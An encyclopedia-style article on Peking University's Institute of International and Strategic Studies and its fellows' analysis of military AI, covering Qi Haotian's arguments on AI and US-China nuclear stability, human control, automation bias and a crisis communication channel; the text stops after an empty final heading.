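# Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies on artificial intelligence and international security

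## The institute, its scholars and what it publishes

The Institute of International and Strategic Studies is a foreign-policy think tank at Peking University in Beijing. Its scholars study world politics, international security and China's relations with other powers, especially the United States, and they write for both Chinese officials and academic readers. The institute abbreviates its name to IISS, PKU, which helps distinguish it from the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. Artificial intelligence is a small part of its work. It has no large AI programme, and the subject comes up mostly in its journal, in seminars and in what a few affiliated scholars publish elsewhere. These scholars are of interest because they advise Chinese ministries and also talk regularly to Americans.

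### From centre to institute

Peking University opened a Center for International and Strategic Studies in May 2007 and turned it into the Institute of International and Strategic Studies (IISS) in October 2013, according to the institute's annual report for 2025. The institute is part of the university's School of International Studies and is housed in the North Pavilion, an old campus building after which most of its events are named. The university invited Dai Bingguo, a former State Councilor, to be its honorary president.

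The founding president is Wang Jisi, a specialist on American foreign policy. He headed the American studies institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences from 1991 to 2005 and sat on the Foreign Ministry's advisory committee on foreign policy from 2008 to 2016. He was still president, and Yu Tiejun one of his vice presidents, at the time of IISS, PKU's *2019 Review · Plans for 2020* (2019). Yu has since succeeded him as president. Yu works on East Asian security and Chinese defence policy, and spent 2018–19 as a Fulbright scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Guan Guihai, a Russia specialist, is executive vice president, and Gui Yongtao, who writes mainly on Japan and the United States, is vice president. Liu Chunmei, the administrative director, became a vice president in September 2025. News items on IISS, PKU's *Communication* page show Yu, Guan and Liu in the same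 posts in the summer of 2026.

The institute is small, with ten staff and ten senior research fellows at the end of 2025. The staff edit, administer and assist with research, and the fellows all hold posts at universities. The fellows' Chinese title in IISS, PKU's *年报* (2023), its annual report, is *teyue yanjiuyuan*, roughly "specially invited researcher". This describes the arrangement better than the English title does, because fellows are affiliated with the institute but have jobs elsewhere.

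### What comes out of the North Pavilion

The institute sorts its publications into three tiers by how long the work takes: a book series for the long term, a journal for the medium term, and three short serials for quick reading (IISS, PKU, *Annual Report 2024*, 2024).

The institute's journal is *China International Strategy Review* (CISR). Springer Nature has published the English edition twice a year since 2019, and World Affairs Press publishes a separate Chinese edition. Wang Jisi is editor-in-chief and Yu Tiejun is executive editor-in-chief. In June 2025 the English edition received its first impact factor, a measure of how often other journals cite it. The figure was 1.2, which placed it 87th of 169 journals in international relations. The first issue of 2026 came out in June, and the institute's *Research* page has a call for papers for 2027, when the journal will become a quarterly.

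The book series consists mostly of translations. In 2023 it added Chinese translations of four foreign works on strategy, including a volume on net assessment and military strategy edited by Thomas Mahnken. In 2025 the institute listed two books: a translation of Michael Desch's *Cult of the Irrelevant*, on the declining influence of American social science on national security policy, and Wang Jisi's *The Story of the Cold War*.

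Of the short serials, only the *International and Strategic Studies Report* carries original analysis. *Think Tank Frontier* tracks news about think tanks, and *Think Tank Digest* summarises what foreign think tanks have published. The annual reports give these counts:

| Issues published | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International and Strategic Studies Report* | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| *Think Tank Frontier* | 12 | 13 | 11 |
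| *Think Tank Digest* | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| CISR, English edition | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| CISR, Chinese edition | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Readers who do not read Chinese see only part of what the institute publishes. The English site's list of the institute's *IISS Report* stops in December 2021, although the institute published fifty issues from 2023 to 2025.

The institute also writes commissioned reports for official clients and internal reports of its own, which nobody outside government sees. By the end of 2023 it had submitted 72 research reports for a single Ministry of Education project, nine of them that year. The public record therefore covers only part of what these scholars write and is probably not representative.

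The institute runs a seminar series for Chinese experts called the North Pavilion Salon. It held seven sessions in 2025, and AI was a listed topic at three. In March the experts discussed Chinese-American competition in AI as part of a session on the Trump administration. The September session, on technology competition, covered AI alongside semiconductors, aerospace and critical minerals. The July session, "Great Power Strategic Stability in the Digital Age", is the closest to the arguments of Qi Haotian, the fellow who has written most on military AI. Its topics included nuclear strategy, the public attribution of cyberattacks and the governance of military AI throughout its life cycle. The institute published a summary of the topics but did not record who argued what.

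### Whose view is it?

A text on military AI that carries the institute's name usually gives one person's view. Western readers, who often want to know what "Peking University" or "the Chinese" think about the subject, can mistake it for the position of the university or the country.

The best evidence of the institute's views is a study issued in its own name, such as the report on technological competition that it published and then withdrew in 2022. Articles in its short serials can't automatically be attributed to the institute. The *International and Strategic Studies Report* has carried pieces by outsiders, including Nabil Fahmy, a former foreign minister of Egypt. The institute's *Think Tank Digest* deliberately carries foreign work, such as an article by Valerie Wirtschafter on generative AI in an election year, in issue 97 from March 2024. The article's selection shows that the editors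 thought Chinese readers should know about it, but not that they agreed with it.

China International Strategy Review (CISR) accepts outside submissions and sends them to double-blind review, in which author and reviewer do not know each other's names. According to its *Aims and scope*, the views it publishes belong to the individual authors, not the institute. In the institute's *CISR Vol.8. No.1* (2026), Zhao Minghao, a fellow, and Jianwen Li write on the American "Tech Right" and its bearing on relations with China, while the American China specialist Michael D. Swaine writes on how to manage a crisis over Taiwan. None of the issue's fourteen titles mentions artificial intelligence.

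The institute's fellows also publish elsewhere, including most of their work on AI. Qi Haotian, a senior research fellow of the institute, contributed an essay on military AI in June 2026 to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), by Xiao, Sun and colleagues. The collection comes from a separate think tank, the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University. Qi signed the essay as associate professor and deputy head of the Department of Security Studies at Peking University's School of International Studies, without mentioning the institute. The volume's introduction, however, credits the essays to researchers from Tsinghua's own AI project team. Readers could therefore attribute the essay to Tsinghua or to the institute, but the byline is the safest guide, and on that basis the argument is Qi's own,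 made from his post at the School.

A handful of people are affiliated with several Chinese institutions, so counting the institutions that hold a given view of military AI will overstate the number of independent opinions.

### The fellows who write on technology

Qi Haotian studies conflict management, social science methods and technological change in world politics. He teaches military science and game theory, and he draws on game theory in his work on when rivals cooperate.

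Li Chen is an associate professor at Renmin University of China, where he directs a centre for international security and strategy. He trained as a military historian, has a doctorate from Cambridge, and holds a non-resident fellowship at Tsinghua's CISS. In September 2025 he published an article in CISR on US-China competition in military technology.

Zhao Minghao is a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai. He spent years in the International Department of the Communist Party's Central Committee, which handles relations with foreign parties. According to his biography in the institute's 2023 annual report, top leaders have written comments on his policy papers several times. He studies American strategy towards China, including on technology. The contents page from SIIS (2026), the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, lists an article by him and Chen Yutong on how the United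 States is reshaping its policy on technological talent.

Lei Shaohua, an associate professor at the School, has a doctorate in political science from the University of Utah. The publications listed in his official biography are about social protest, microblogging and land management, so his work is less closely related to AI. But in May 2023 he and Qi represented the institute at an online conference on AI governance that the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, organised for institutes from many countries.

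### Who pays and who asks

Party and state bodies commission much of the institute's research. In 2025 it took on two assignments for a bureau of the Central National Security Commission (the Party body that coordinates security policy) and one project each for the Foreign Ministry, the Ministry of Commerce, Beijing's municipal security commission and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The National Social Science Fund, the state's main source of social science grants, paid for two new projects that year, while four large ones continued from earlier years. In 2023 the institute had a project for the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which regulates the Chinese internet.

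Private money comes from foundations with an interest in relations with America. The China-United States Exchange Foundation (CUSEF), in Hong Kong, paid for a project that was still running in 2025. It also says it supported that year's North Pavilion Dialogue, the institute's annual meeting of former statesmen and scholars (CUSEF, 2025). The institute also thanks the Tung Foundation of Hong Kong and the Pacific International Exchange Foundation. Its list of projects for 2025 gives clients but not titles or sums, so an outsider cannot tell whether any of the commissioned work concerned AI.

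Some of the bodies that the institute advises also pay it. Those it advises include the Party's Foreign Affairs Office and International Department, the Foreign Ministry, and two institutions of the People's Liberation Army: the National Defense University, which trains senior officers, and the Academy of Military Science, the army's main centre for doctrine. An early list of members, in the institute's *2015 Annual Report*, includes a major general who was then a vice president of the National Defense University.

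All this can be read as a sign that the institute has access to officials. Ministries that come back year after year presumably find the work useful, and the Foreign Ministry has named the institute or its predecessor a key partner for policy research six times running since 2009. Scholars in that position hear which questions officials are asking, and some of this should show up in what they publish. The institute also received a delegation from a research centre of the Party's International Department on May 19, 2026, and the deputy head of the American embassy came to see Wang Jisi on June 12. Few places in Beijing can give a foreign reader a better idea of which views can be held and voiced near the top of China's leadership.

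The same facts also suggest limits on what the institute publishes. It depends on official commissions, so it has good reason not to embarrass its clients in public. Yu Tiejun's foreword to the 2025 report describes it as "aligning with and serving national strategy", and the institute counts guiding the public's understanding of national security among its tasks. On this reading, its scholars would leave sensitive material out of their published articles, especially what the People's Liberation Army is building.

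Both readings seem right, but they apply to different uses of the texts. When a fellow repeats the official position, that is weak evidence of what he believes. When he concedes a Chinese weakness, or a danger in a Chinese programme, that is stronger evidence, because he had some reason to keep quiet. Silence proves very little either way. A commission shows that an official wanted advice, but he may not have taken it.

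### Some terms of the trade

Track II dialogue means talks between scholars and former officials of two countries, outside official diplomacy. Participants can raise ideas that no government has approved, and they report back to people still in office. In 2023 the institute held Track II talks with the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington on how to revive academic exchange. Twelve American scholars came to the North Pavilion in July for a day and a half of discussion and then visited the Foreign Ministry. In October twelve Chinese scholars went to Washington, met eighteen Americans in private, and afterwards spoke with officials from the State Department, the National Security Council and the Pentagon. Tsinghua's CISS is more active in Track II dialogue on AI, and has held fourteen rounds of talks with the Brookings Institution since October 2019, as Xiao and colleagues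 report. In May 2026 the two countries' presidents agreed to launch a separate, official dialogue on AI.

"Intelligentized" warfare is a Chinese military term for warfare in which AI is built into weapons, intelligence and command. It follows "informatized" warfare, in which sensors and networks carry data quickly to the people who make decisions. In intelligentized warfare, software does part of the decision-making. It may combine reports from many sources, propose targets to a commander, or steer a drone that has lost contact with its operator. Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization" of the armed forces, so the term is part of official policy as well as theory.

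A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. It depends on how many weapons survive. Suppose a country has 100 missiles and an attacker can destroy 90 of them before launch. The remaining ten may still be enough to ruin the attacker's largest cities, in which case the attack makes no sense. If the attacker learns to find and destroy 99, both sides will judge the attack differently, even though neither has built a new warhead. This is why nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines and move them on trucks, and why better means of finding them cause alarm.

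Strategic stability is the condition in which nuclear powers have little incentive to strike first or to race for arms. It usually depends on both sides having secure second-strike capabilities. Neither can then disarm the other, so neither gains by striking first or needs more weapons to feel safe. Since 2026 the phrase has also had a looser political meaning. According to a November item on the *Research* page of CISS, Tsinghua University, the Chinese and American presidents have proposed "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", which covers the whole relationship, including trade and diplomacy. Qi Haotian uses the term in its older, narrower sense when writing about AI and nuclear forces.

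## How military AI could upset stability between China and the United States

Qi (2021) argues in *‘Smart’ warfare and China–U.S. stability*, which the institute's journal CISR put online in January 2022, that both the capabilities and the limitations of AI can destabilise relations between two nuclear powers. A system that can find all of a country's missiles frightens that country, and one that mistakes an exercise for an attack can start an unintended war.

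Both armed forces hope that AI will improve their situational awareness, meaning their ability to perceive what is happening, understand it and predict what comes next. The Pentagon's Project Maven, for example, uses algorithms to analyse drone footage. Qi reports that the Pentagon's unclassified AI budget grew from $600 million in fiscal year 2016 to $2.5 billion in 2021. He says China is behind in basic algorithms, software frameworks and high-end chips but faces fewer obstacles to collecting data. The article is a better guide to how a Chinese scholar sees American plans than to what the People's Liberation Army is building, because Qi names American programmes but describes Chinese ones mostly in general terms.

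### When the technology works

Qi uses game theory to explain the first danger. Two rivals who expect to deal with each other for a long time can cooperate without much trust, because each can punish the other later. Game theorists call the weight of those later dealings the "shadow of the future". Qi describes the possibility of a second nuclear strike as another round of the game, which gives both sides a reason to hold back. More precise and efficient weapons make a single decisive blow more plausible, so later rounds matter less and that reason weakens.

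Qi gives no numbers, but an invented example shows the mechanism. Two countries play a prisoner's dilemma over and over. In each round, each country either holds back or tries to gain an edge. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if neither does, each gets 1. A country that betrays a restrained rival gets 5 and the rival gets 0. Each threatens that after one betrayal it will never hold back again. Let w be the chance that another round follows. Then:

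- Lasting restraint is worth 3/(1 − w).
- Betrayal is worth 5 + w/(1 − w), that is, 5 now and 1 in every later round.
- Restraint pays as long as w is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

When w, the chance of a next round, is 0.9, restraint is worth 30 and betrayal 14. If both countries came to fear a disarming strike and put w at only 0.4, restraint would be worth 5 and betrayal about 5.7. Betrayal would then be the better choice, although neither country had become more hostile. At 0.6, restraint would still be ahead, by 7.5 to 6.5. On this model, AI could lower w a good deal without visible effect, and a small further drop could then do great harm.

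The model fits nuclear weapons only loosely because it leaves out the fear of being the victim. Its threshold of 0.5 does not depend on the victim's payoff, which is 0 in the example. In a nuclear crisis, leaders fear that outcome most, and their fear would probably do more to cause a hasty launch than the hope of gaining 5.

The second danger is that AI could expose nuclear forces. Better analysis of surveillance data, networks of autonomous sensors and automatic target recognition could let a technologically superior country track a smaller power's nuclear weapons and aim at them. Qi gives the United States as an example of the superior country and China as an example of the smaller power. He adds that the danger exists even if the stronger country lacks this ability, as long as the other side fears that it has it. This makes the danger hard to remove, since no country can easily prove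 that it lacks a piece of software.

The third danger is that AI blurs the line between conventional and nuclear operations. It could allow conventional weapons to destroy nuclear ones, even missiles in hardened silos. An attacker might see such a strike as a way to keep the war conventional, but the victim would see its deterrent disappearing and have a strong reason to fire its remaining nuclear weapons. Beijing now has a similar worry, which Jiang calls "cross-domain entanglement" in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 was the first to give a chapter to outer space, cyberspace and AI.

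The fourth danger is cyber conflict, which also pushes each side to act quickly. Defensive measures in a rival's network can look like preparations for an attack, and the American doctrine of "defending forward" makes the two harder to tell apart. If AI makes it easier to disable an opponent's sensors, each side has a reason to act before it loses its own. The fifth danger is that faster decisions leave less time for diplomacy and could turn a crisis into a war, or a conventional war into a nuclear one.

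The sixth is ethical misjudgment. Qi recalls missions that failed after shepherds spotted the soldiers, including American special forces in Afghanistan. Software designed only for efficiency might recommend killing the shepherds. That would be an atrocity, but Qi does not really show how it would bring two nuclear powers closer to war, so this is the weakest of the six arguments about stability.

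He also sees a benefit in AI's ability to run war games with many actors and adjustable conditions, which could show leaders the consequences of a rash move.

### When it fails

A model is "overfitted" when it matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on anything else. A system trained on ten years of a rival's naval exercises might recognise every one of them and misread the next. Qi thinks overfitting is especially serious in war, because the system has no relevant examples when an opponent departs from past patterns. It might not distinguish a bluff from the start of a massive attack. If it underrates the threat, deterrence may fail, and if it overrates the threat, its owner may escalate needlessly.

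Opponents can also deceive such systems. Small changes to an image can make software misidentify what it shows, and specially designed glasses can defeat face recognition. An enemy who corrupted a weapon's software might turn the weapon on its owners. In theory, a third party could use such tricks to make China and the United States misjudge each other.

Some failures come from the people using the system. Officers who cannot see why a system made a recommendation may distrust it when it is right. They may also misunderstand what the system is doing, and if it has replaced them in the process, nobody will notice when it breaks down. Qi adds the moral problem that a machine trained on past operations learns what succeeded and what failed but cannot determine which lessons it ought to follow.

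Military AI can be described as both too strong and too weak because its strengths and weaknesses concern different tasks. According to Qi, machines are better at perceiving the current state of a battlefield, and humans are better at grasping where it is heading. Such a system could locate a missile launcher accurately but badly misjudge why it had moved, which is arguably the worst combination for a crisis.

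### What has changed since 2021

Qi's explanation of AI's weaknesses is now outdated. He wrote that all existing AI was narrow, that it had no place for common sense, and that the current family of algorithms might be running out of potential. He expected fundamental limits without breakthroughs such as advanced quantum computers. By 2026, general-purpose models could do a very wide range of tasks without being trained for each one. They were still neural networks and did not need quantum computers.

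Some of Qi's conclusions depended on that judgment and no longer hold. A current model can at least suggest several explanations for an unfamiliar manoeuvre, so it is no longer safe to assume that software will be helpless when an opponent does something new. The distinction between machines that perceive and humans who understand is no longer clear either. Qi also thought AI was far from ready for advanced command roles. While that was true, commanders had an obvious reason not to hand those roles over, and that reassurance is now gone.

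Overfitting remains a problem in nuclear early warning because there is no large record of nuclear attacks to learn from, so developers would have to train a warning system on simulated ones, as Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Deception and opacity also remain problems because engineers still cannot fully explain why a large model gives a particular answer.

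The dangers that come from AI's strengths have mostly grown. More capable AI extracts more from sensor data, works faster and gives officers better reasons to rely on it. It can also justify its errors fluently, which makes them harder to reject. The article's first list therefore now supports its argument more than the second does.

Qi's later work fits this shift. *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, June 2026) kept the two-sided argument but dropped the claims about common sense and a technical ceiling. It also sorted the effects of AI by level of war.

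At the tactical level, AI processes intelligence, runs unmanned systems and shortens the time between spotting a target and hitting it. Competition is most direct here, but the scope of each application is fairly limited. At the operational level, which covers a whole theatre of war, software merges reports from different services and regions and helps commanders allocate firepower. Qi thinks an isolated incident could escalate at this level too fast for commanders to control, and that the software might even "seduce" them. At the strategic level, the stronger side may be tempted to try to remove the other's second-strike capability, and the weaker side may feel it must use its weapons or lose them.

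The levels are useful mainly for showing how a problem at one level could spread to another. If a drone fires by mistake, that is a tactical accident. It becomes a strategic one if the theatre's software classifies the shot as the start of an offensive and proposes strikes on radars that also serve the other side's nuclear forces.

Qi warns that China and the United States could "win the race but lose security". He considers this worse than an ordinary security dilemma, in which states that only want to keep what they have end up frightening each other. He writes that both sides want to use the technology to change things in their own favour, which is a notable claim for a Chinese scholar to publish. He repeats the official line that China does not seek an AI arms race, but in his own analysis China is helping to drive one.

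### Why a human in the loop may not be in control

The usual answer to these dangers is a "human in the loop", a person who decides when the system starts or stops any action. With a "human on the loop", the system acts without prior approval while a person supervises it. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons.

Qi accepts the principle but calls it only a partial solution. He argues that the machine still shapes what the person in the loop sees, believes and decides. For example, software might screen ten thousand sensor reports and show an officer five of them, with a recommended response and four minutes to decide. She could reject the recommendation, but she would be judging it on evidence the same software selected, without knowing what was in the other 9,995 reports.

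Qi offers no data for this claim, but Horowitz does. Horowitz is an American political scientist who worked on emerging military capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024. He describes "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine over one's own better judgment. In experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events the aid failed to flag, and they followed its wrong advice when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

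The best-known case of a person resisting a machine is that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly reported a warning of an American nuclear attack as a malfunction. Horowitz worries that a future officer in Petrov's position would defer to a system that had earned far more trust. His evidence supports a milder conclusion than Qi's view that AI is bound to neutralise human control at least in part. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that overconfidence is worst among people with little knowledge of AI, which suggests that training can reduce it.

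Military pressure, however, favours less human involvement. Qi gives the example of hypersonic missiles, which can travel at more than ten times the speed of sound and manoeuvre to avoid detection. A defender has good reason to automate the sensors that look for them. This is risky even though the sensors are purely defensive, because a false alarm still reaches the people who decide whether to retaliate. In 2021 Qi thought incompatible sensors were an obstacle to on-the-loop designs, which is an engineering problem and probably temporary.

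Chinese specialists disagree about how much to delegate to AI. IISS, PKU's *CISR Vol.1, No.1* (2019), the journal's first issue, lists an article by Zhu Qichao and Long Kun on how AI would affect relations with the United States. Qi cites other work by both, placing Zhu among those who hope AI will give China an advantage and Long among those who want humans to prevail over machines.

By 2026 Qi was explaining the problem more clearly, describing AI as "embedded" at many points in large systems of people and machines. A promise that humans will decide whether to launch therefore covers only the last step. The promise is still worth having because it rules out automatic launch, but it doesn't cover the warning, the intelligence summary or the list of options that a president sees before deciding.

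### Horowitz's case for less alarm

Horowitz thinks there are logical arguments for both alarm and calm, and that the evidence to settle the matter does not yet exist. He thinks the effect of AI depends mainly on second-strike capabilities. A country that is sure it can retaliate has little reason to risk using unreliable software in its nuclear forces, but a country that has doubts may be tempted to.

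Several of his points apply directly to Qi's list. Militaries want weapons that work, and leaders want to keep control over escalation, so neither has much reason to automate a nuclear launch. Finding mobile missiles is only the first step in destroying them. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour is ten kilometres away after fifteen minutes, and an attacker would have to hit all the launchers at about the same time. At sea, tracking submarines would require huge numbers of quiet, long-lasting sensors, and underwater communication is difficult regardless of the software.

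He also argues that speed can help, because leaders have more time to think if AI detects a launch sooner. This does not refute Qi, because AI in the attacker's forces can take away the minutes that AI in an early-warning system adds. Leaders could end up with more time or less.

Horowitz's more original point is that people often trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and finally about as much as its performance warrants. Automation bias is most dangerous in the first stage. In the second, a military might ignore a good system that could have exposed a false alarm. Qi's lists would be better if they included these stages, since the same software can be dangerous when it is new and fairly safe ten years later.

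Horowitz's reassurance about surveillance depends on the pace of progress, however, and he says the risks would grow if technology moved faster than most experts assume. To show how much experts disagree, he cites a 2017 survey in which the average respondent expected AI to do mathematical research in about 45 years. By 2026, AI systems were solving long-standing open problems in mathematics. Because software has advanced sooner than expected, his reassurance now depends more on the limits of batteries and communications and on the physics of the sea. It is presumably stronger for submarines than for missiles on trucks.

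In Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, a Chinese arms control specialist describes American efforts to detect Chinese submarines and watch mobile missiles from space. Strategists call such efforts to reduce an enemy's ability to retaliate "damage limitation", the subject of a 2024 CISR article by Li Bin and Wu Riqiang. The essay adds that missile defence alarms Chinese experts most. An American first strike would destroy most of China's weapons, and a few interceptors might then stop the rest. AI is therefore only part of the threat China sees, and restraint in military AI alone would not remove it.

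Based on these two sources, Horowitz's theory gives fairly little reason to worry about Washington and much more to worry about Beijing. Chinese scholars consider their country's ability to retaliate limited, and that is when Horowitz expects governments to take risks. He also thinks autocratic leaders may like automation because it makes them less dependent on officers who might disobey, and that this is especially likely in Leninist systems such as China's. However, the Brookings essay reports that Chinese scholars agree humans should decide on any use of nuclear weapons.

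China's nuclear build-up worries many Americans, but it could make China's use of AI safer, because a larger arsenal that is more certain to survive an attack would give Beijing less reason to automate. Horowitz raises this possibility for vulnerable nuclear powers in general, but only in a footnote.

In July 2025 the institute held a seminar on the subject with scholars from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, Peking University, Renmin University and China Foreign Affairs University. According to Qin (2025), in *Seminar on “Great Power Strategic Stability in the Digital Age”*, they expected AI to alter the conditions for strategic stability but thought the traditional theory still had explanatory power. That seems right. Stability still depends mainly on whether each side can retaliate, and AI matters largely because it affects that ability or people's beliefs about it.

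### What Qi recommended in 2021

Qi ended his article with proposals sorted by how realistic he thought they were. The two governments could start with talks on how international law limits military AI, on civilian technology with military uses, on fail-safe mechanisms, and on AI-driven cyberattacks against strategic assets. He wanted direct exchanges between political and military decision-makers, some of which could take place in the official AI dialogue agreed in May 2026.

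He also wanted machines to learn and understand human values instead of just following programmed rules. This might prevent some of the ethical failures, but it would do little to keep nuclear forces hidden, since a system that fully shared its commander's values could still find the other side's missiles.

The proposals that deal with that danger are among those he rated low in feasibility. They include limits on AI in nuclear command, a ban on attacks against the sensors and communications that serve nuclear forces, and a ban on using autonomous weapons against missile submarines and intercontinental missiles. Verification would be hard because, as Horowitz notes, outsiders cannot directly observe how autonomous a system is. A ban on use would also leave the ability in place, and Qi himself argues that the mere belief in such an ability is enough to upset the balance.

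## When rivals cooperate on AI risk, and what they could agree

China and the United States compete hard over military AI, yet in November 2024 their presidents agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. A single scale from competition to cooperation doesn't describe this relationship well. Qi Haotian proposed a replacement in *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism"), a 2025 article in the Chinese journal 国际政治研究. He argues that the same two countries can race over one AI risk and cooperate on another, and that two properties of the risk help explain which they do. He acknowledges that geopolitics and leaders' judgment matter too.

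### Two properties of a risk

Qi defines an AI application's risk level as how much harm it could do. Some official schemes also count how likely the harm is, but Qi leaves this out because it would overlap with his other variable. He places failures in weapons, power grids, medical diagnosis and the handling of sensitive data among the higher risks, and failures in shopping recommendations, stock control, teaching software and games among the lower ones.

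Risk identifiability is how likely someone is to detect a given risk. Engineers can often find a faulty algorithm or a data leak by testing and auditing a system before it does damage. They are much less likely to find a problem that appears only when several systems interact, when conditions change, or after years of use.

If both sides can see a risk, Qi argues, they can more easily trust each other or at least agree on what threatens them. If they can't, each suspects the other's intentions or competence. The risk level then affects how strongly they lean towards cooperation or away from it. This gives four kinds of relation, shown here with the cases he assigns to them:

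| | Higher risk | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| Easier to identify | Joint prevention and control: nuclear risk control | Joint development: green industry |
| Harder to identify | Race and confrontation: military modernisation, large language models | Cautious isolation: computing power and energy |

Qi calls joint prevention and control "negative" cooperation because the parties only want to avoid accidents and misjudgments. In joint development, they share research and open their markets to gain something. Countries in a race build up their own defences, restrict technology and look for partners against the other side. Under cautious isolation, countries minimise contact and protect their data because no common danger is urgent enough to justify cooperation.

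### How Qi places his cases

On nuclear risk control, Qi cites the presidents' statement and discussions among scholars and officials about hotlines and incident reports. He puts some civilian agreements in the same category, such as the European Union and Japan's agreement on data flows, which took effect in the summer of 2024.

His main green example is farming, where rich and poor countries share AI tools for monitoring crops, planning irrigation and predicting pests. He cites an OECD report on a Korean programme in Kenya. He also mentions a Chinese-German digital factory project, citing Siemens's own page about its Nanjing factory.

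On military modernisation, he discusses AI in cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, where a malfunction could set off a wider conflict. He describes only American efforts to gain an advantage, although a race involves more than one country. On large language models, he focuses on DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model of January 2025 made Washington more inclined to control technology.

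Qi cites an early 2024 warning from the International Energy Agency that AI could greatly increase electricity use. Governments have mostly dealt with this separately. He adds that cheaper models might even raise total consumption, because more people would use them.

### Does the theory hold up?

Qi's definitions suggest that his two variables are linked, though he sees no obvious link. He describes lower risks partly as those that regulators and engineers can contain, and people can only contain a problem they have noticed. An unnoticed flaw also has more time to spread.

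Some correlation between how serious a risk is and how hard it is to identify would not ruin the theory, as long as each of the four categories has real examples. But if serious risks were nearly always hard to identify and mild ones nearly always easy, only race and joint development would remain, and those are the two ends of the old scale. The theory's contribution therefore depends on the other two cases, nuclear risk control and energy.

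The energy example is weak support. Electricity use is easy to measure, and the agency's warning shows that experts had already identified the problem. Qi explains the lack of cooperation by saying that the risk doesn't directly threaten national security, which is about the level of the risk.

The nuclear case is more puzzling. Qi lists decision aids, complex military applications and combinations of many systems among the things whose risks are hard to identify. AI in nuclear command could involve all three, so by his definitions it should lead to a race. He doesn't really explain why he counts its risks as identifiable, and mostly stresses how terrible a failure would be.

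Qi's theory could still fit this case if each risk were classified separately. It is easy to picture a machine launching a missile by itself and to write a promise not to allow it, but much harder to say how a flawed early-warning system would behave in a crisis. The presidents' promise covers only the launch, which is roughly what the theory would then predict.

A simpler explanation, though, is that the promise required both governments to give up very little, since neither had much reason to automate a launch. A better test would be a limit that was easy to define but required a major sacrifice, such as a ban on a dangerous weapon that one side was about to deploy. The two governments had announced no such limit by mid-November 2026, so the simpler explanation looks at least as good.

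Qi's cases illustrate the theory more than they test it. He chose each one because it was typical of the relation it represents, and a case that didn't fit would not have seemed typical. Friendship between governments could also explain several of them. The European Union and Japan already get on well, while his examples of racing are between the United States and China. The more useful evidence comes from pairs that are not allies, such as the Chinese and European transport associations that renewed a partnership in September 2024. To test the theory, researchers would have to classify a long list of AI risks before looking at how countries behaved, then check whether the classifications matched the behavior.

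### When two sides judge a risk differently

Qi thinks that the identifiability of a risk is fairly objective but that countries judge its level partly by their own values, institutions and interests. If a risk is easy to identify, the side that considers it small will want to cooperate, and the side that considers it large will take precautions. His example is data protection, which worries China and the European Union more than it worries the United States. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an arrangement for transferring data across the Atlantic. A new one followed only after the United States had strengthened its protections, so in that case, at least, the more worried side set the terms.

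Qi expects that if a risk is hard to identify, disagreement about its level will cause friction. He gives the example of lethal autonomous weapons. The United States emphasises keeping them under control, while Russia stresses their military advantages and resists international limits. But Russia may see the same risk as the United States and want the weapons more. That would matter for diplomacy, because better evidence can correct a mistaken estimate of risk but probably won't change what a government wants.

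Countries can also differ in their ability to identify dangers, a point Qi largely leaves out. A country with better laboratories may find a danger that its rival has missed but be unable to prove it without revealing how it tests its own weapons.

Relations can also change. Qi expects better technology and more data to make some risks easier to identify, which could lead rivals to stop racing and work together on prevention. New abilities could have the opposite effect. The idea of making risks easier to identify is the most practical part of the theory, because two rivals can help each other see particular risks more clearly even if they can't easily make AI harmless or decide to trust each other.

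### A line for checking what has gone wrong

Qi's main proposal of 2026 would do roughly that, although he doesn't connect it to his theory. It appears in his essay on military AI in the June report by Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua's CISS, and the views are his own. The version he published on China-US Focus on June 12 is nearly identical, but lacks the Tsinghua text's sentence calling for commitments not to use nuclear weapons first.

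He wants a communication channel with a narrow job. During an incident, officials would not use it to solve the crisis or settle who was to blame. They would try to establish whether an AI-related anomaly was "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading". A spoofed system is one that somebody has fed false signals, and a degraded one is working badly. Qi also lists what the two sides should be able to exchange quickly:

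- the time window of the incident
- the sector affected
- how confident they are, at first, about who or what caused it
- any signs of spoofing
- the steps taken to stop it spreading

Suppose Chinese coastal radar software reports forty aircraft that no other sensor detects. Beijing could tell Washington that the fault began at 02:10, that it affects air surveillance on one stretch of coast, and that the cause is unknown. It could add that the tracks are suspiciously regular and that engineers have disconnected the system. American officers who saw Chinese fighters taking off would then have an explanation other than an attack.

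The model is the Cold War hotline. Dong Ting, a fellow at CISS, writes in the same report that one of Khrushchev's messages during the Cuban missile crisis took almost twelve hours to receive and decode. Washington and Moscow agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and used it during wars in 1967, 1971 and 1973. She thinks the hotline gave leaders a few hours to avoid irreversible decisions, though it settled none of their basic disputes.

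An AI incident is harder to report than a leader's intentions because the sender may not know what is happening either. Reporting it could also be dangerous. In the radar example, Beijing would be telling its main rival that part of its coast was poorly watched. A country preparing an attack could also report a false malfunction to explain its movements. Qi's narrow template limits how much each side reveals, but it doesn't give the receiver a way to check the message. The channel would probably work best for accidents in fairly calm times, when countries would risk little by admitting a fault and have little reason to lie.

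### Rules and shared testing

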